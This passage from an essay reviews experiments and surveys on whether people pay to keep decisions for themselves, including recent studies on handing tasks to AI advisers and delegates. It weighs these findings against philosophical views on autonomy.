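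Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot reached a similar conclusion in *The Intrinsic Value of Choice* (2017). Participants could choose for themselves in a simple task or delegate, and they delegated less often than they should have to end up with the most money, both when they could gain money and when they could lose it. The researchers accounted for how good participants thought they were at the task, so overconfidence doesn't explain the result if, as with the quiz, people reported their confidence accurately. Participants also seemed to know that they were giving up money, which makes a simple mistake less likely.

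### What are people paying for?

These experiments give fairly good evidence that some people will pay to keep control, but they could have several reasons for paying. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* suggests that people want authorship of what happens to them. This would explain why people often refuse to use an algorithm that predicts much better than they do, but accept it if they can adjust its answer slightly. The same article cites an experiment by Neri and Rommeswinkel in which people disliked having others affect their earnings. Someone with that dislike wants to be left alone, and may not care about making the decision herself.

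Scanlon's reasons suggest other explanations. Betting on a stranger's answer to a reasoning question might feel like admitting that one isn't very clever, even if nobody else will know. A bet on a puzzle seems to express much less about a person than a choice of career or partner does. If self-expression is the main reason to choose for oneself, these experiments may have used choices where that reason applies only weakly. We also can't tell from them how much people would still give up if they had asked for help and nobody had implied that they needed it.

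Economists usually infer what makes people better off from what they choose. In *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* (2024), Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky argue that this is difficult when choosing itself causes guilt, pride or anxiety. Suppose Ana picks the bank over the boatyard because she would feel irresponsible turning down the salary. If someone had assigned her to the boatyard, she might have been happier there and felt no guilt. Her choice shows which job she prefers to choose, which may not be the job she would prefer to have. Asking her whether she wants someone else to choose doesn't solve the problem, because she might feel guilty about saying yes. Bernheim and colleagues propose describing outcomes partly by the feelings they produce, so that a job someone chose and the same job assigned to them can count as different outcomes.

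### Activities people want to keep from AI

People who hand a task to an AI may worry about its competence, their privacy, or losing something they like doing. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults with experience of AI about 45 activities in nine areas of life. Each person considered one activity from each area and said how much of it they would want an AI to do if the AI could do all of it.

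Respondents wanted the AI to do the whole task in 15% of cases and none of it in 16%. They were most willing to hand over travel and communication, and least willing to hand over mental health and emotional support, where 32% of answers were "none". This fits the suggestion that people can reasonably treat choosing a pension differently from choosing a partner, but respondents were divided on personal finance, where about 19% wanted no help from AI and 17% wanted it to do everything.

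Trust was by far the best predictor of willingness to delegate. On a five-point scale, each extra point of trust in the AI was associated with about 0.47 points more willingness, after the researchers adjusted for other answers. Each extra point of worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling was associated with about 0.08 points less. So most of the reluctance could come from doubts about results, which a better AI would resolve. The worry about fulfilment had a weaker association with willingness, but it is more relevant to Ana because a better AI would not remove it.

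People weren't noticeably less willing to delegate activities whose results affected their long-term well-being or identity. This doesn't rule out the idea that people keep choices that express who they are, because the question was about an activity's results, and expression also depends on who performs the activity. For example, a groom may want to write his own wedding speech even if it has no long-term effect on anyone's identity.

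Wheeler and colleagues also asked people who wanted some help how the AI should give it. Many wanted it to do much of the work and leave the important decisions to them. One person would let it arrange an appointment but wanted it to "ask for my approval before confirming". The researchers emphasize this preference for "bounded autonomy", but only 9% of the answers explicitly asked to keep approval, choice or the final say. The others may have taken that control for granted or not cared much about it. The survey also gave people who rejected AI a list of reasons, including that mistakes would be too serious, that the task felt too personal and that they enjoyed doing it. The researchers don't report how many people chose each reason, which would have been the most direct test of Scanlon's distinctions.

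### Advice or delegation in a negotiation

A survey can't show whether people would pay for the arrangements they say they prefer. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips for money in groups of three. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same AI model. The "Advisor" recommended a move, which the player could change. The "Coach" commented on a move the player had planned. The "Delegate" made the move for the player, who couldn't veto it. Players could also take any turn without the AI.

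When players were asked which they would use again, 44% chose the Advisor, 19% the Delegate and 15% the Coach, while 21% wanted none of them. One player who preferred the Advisor wrote, "I also like that I still have full control." Yet groups with the Delegate did best, capturing about 8 percentage points more of the possible gains from trade than groups in an earlier experiment without AI. Groups with the Advisor captured less than 1 point more.

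The evidence that these people gave up money for control is weak. After the researchers corrected for making three comparisons, the Delegate groups' gain was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.10), and the gain for individual players was smaller and less certain. Within the Delegate games, people who never let the AI propose a trade did slightly better than those who did. Those who never delegated may have been better negotiators to begin with, and some of the benefit of delegating may also have gone to other players.

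The players also had no way of knowing how good the AI was, because the instructions deliberately didn't mention that it outperformed people. Someone unsure of an adviser's quality has a good reason to want a veto, even if she cares only about money. Time pressure also put the Advisor at a disadvantage, because players had 60 seconds to propose a trade and spent about 10 of them waiting for the AI, which left less time to consider its recommendation.

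When players did ask the Advisor for a proposal, they submitted it unchanged 71% of the time. Many seem to have cared more about having the power to overrule the AI than about using that power. Zhu and colleagues suggest letting an AI act unless the person vetoes its move within a set period. This might satisfy someone who wants the final say, though probably not someone who wants to negotiate for themselves.

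### Agreeing with an adviser's reasons

People might be more willing to defer to an adviser who shares their reasons. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 121 people in the United States and Britain. A questionnaire first measured how much each person valued things such as achievement, security and caring for others. They then read eight everyday dilemmas, with replies from three AI advisers.

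Suppose someone who cares more about friends than achievement has to choose between going to a friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation. One adviser would recommend the party because going shows care for the friend. Another would recommend it because it would help the person's reputation. A third would recommend staying home because a good friend doesn't overextend herself.

People most often wanted to ask the adviser that shared their values but recommended the option those values didn't favour. They chose it 40% of the time, compared with 31% for the adviser that shared their values and recommended the option those values favoured, and 29% for the one that recommended the favoured option without sharing their values. Perhaps they wanted to hear the best case against their own inclination, made in terms they cared about. But the researchers inferred that inclination from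 the questionnaire and didn't ask what each person would do. Someone who values friendship highly might still have planned to stay home, and the adviser that shared her values but recommended staying home would then have agreed with her.

This preference disappeared when people chose advisers for new tasks, such as answering an apology or screening job applicants. They were also much less willing to let an adviser act for them than to consult one, rejecting all three advisers in 38% of cases rather than 12% on the same tasks. People can apparently be willing to listen to an adviser because it shares their reasons, but still unwilling to let it act for them.

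In another part of the study, people could reply to a friend who wanted advice themselves or edit a reply drafted by an AI. Those who held one value much more strongly than its opposite wrote the reply themselves 41% of the time, while those whose values were more evenly balanced did so 16% of the time. This fits Scanlon's point about expression, since advice to a friend shows what the writer cares about. But Park and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory, and people with strong values may simply have doubted that an AI would get those values right. All the tasks were also hypothetical, so people lost nothing by refusing help.

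### Paying not to choose

Some people pay to avoid a decision. Besides the few who paid to bet on a stranger in the quiz, the clearest example comes from *What You Don't Know Won't Hurt Me* (2006), in which Dana, Cain and Dawes gave people $10 to divide with a stranger however they liked. Each person could instead leave with $9, and the stranger would get nothing and never know about the choice. About a third left, even though they could have made more money by keeping all $10, or been more generous by keeping $9 and giving the stranger $1.

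They seem to have paid to avoid disappointing a stranger who expected a share, not to avoid choosing itself. When the stranger would never learn about the choice, whether or not they left, almost nobody paid to leave. In the same way, a person invited to two friends' weddings on the same day might gladly let an adviser choose between them, so that she doesn't have to turn one down herself.

Choosing can also hurt when no one else is judging. In *Tragic Choices* (2009), Botti, Orfali and Iyengar studied people facing real or imagined decisions about whether to end life support for their infants. Those who made the decision themselves felt worse than those whose doctors made it. A parent could reasonably want to be spared this and still think that the decision belonged to the parents.

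How much people will pay to keep a decision depends on the decision, so an average over many decisions would hide the differences. The same person might pay to choose her own flat, pay to avoid choosing between nursing homes for her parents, and not care who picks her pension fund.

### What a price can show

When economists call the value of a decision right "intrinsic", they usually mean the part of its price that money and information don't explain. Someone may pay to decide because she enjoys it, or because she would regret a bad result less if it were her own doing. An economist could count both as part of the right's intrinsic value. Philosophers use the word more strictly and would call both instrumental, because she wants the decision for the sake of a feeling. Feelings like these could account for all of the 17% in Bartling and colleagues' experiment.

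What people give up to keep a decision still shows that they don't always treat it as merely a way of getting the best result, and it gives a rough idea of how much they are willing to lose. If Ana's good depends on what she wants, her adviser has a reason to let her choose when she would stand by the sacrifice after seeing exactly what she lost. That reason is much weaker if she would make the sacrifice without noticing the loss. Researchers could test whether people stand by such sacrifices by showing them what they had given up and letting them switch.

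Someone who agrees with Valdman that managing one's own life has no value of its own can accept all of these results. People also pay for lottery tickets and lucky charms, which doesn't prove that they are better off. The payments could be explained by habits people formed when they had bad advisers. Refuting Valdman's view would require showing that people were right to pay, which can't be established from how much they paid.

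Even if people gave up nothing to keep a decision, self-governance could still be valuable. Enoch thinks people mostly govern their own lives by pursuing other things, so he wouldn't expect them to give up much for autonomy itself. A person can also fail to want something that is good for her. The deferential wife would presumably give up nothing to choose her own dinner guests, and those who think her life lacks something see her not wanting to choose as part of the problem.
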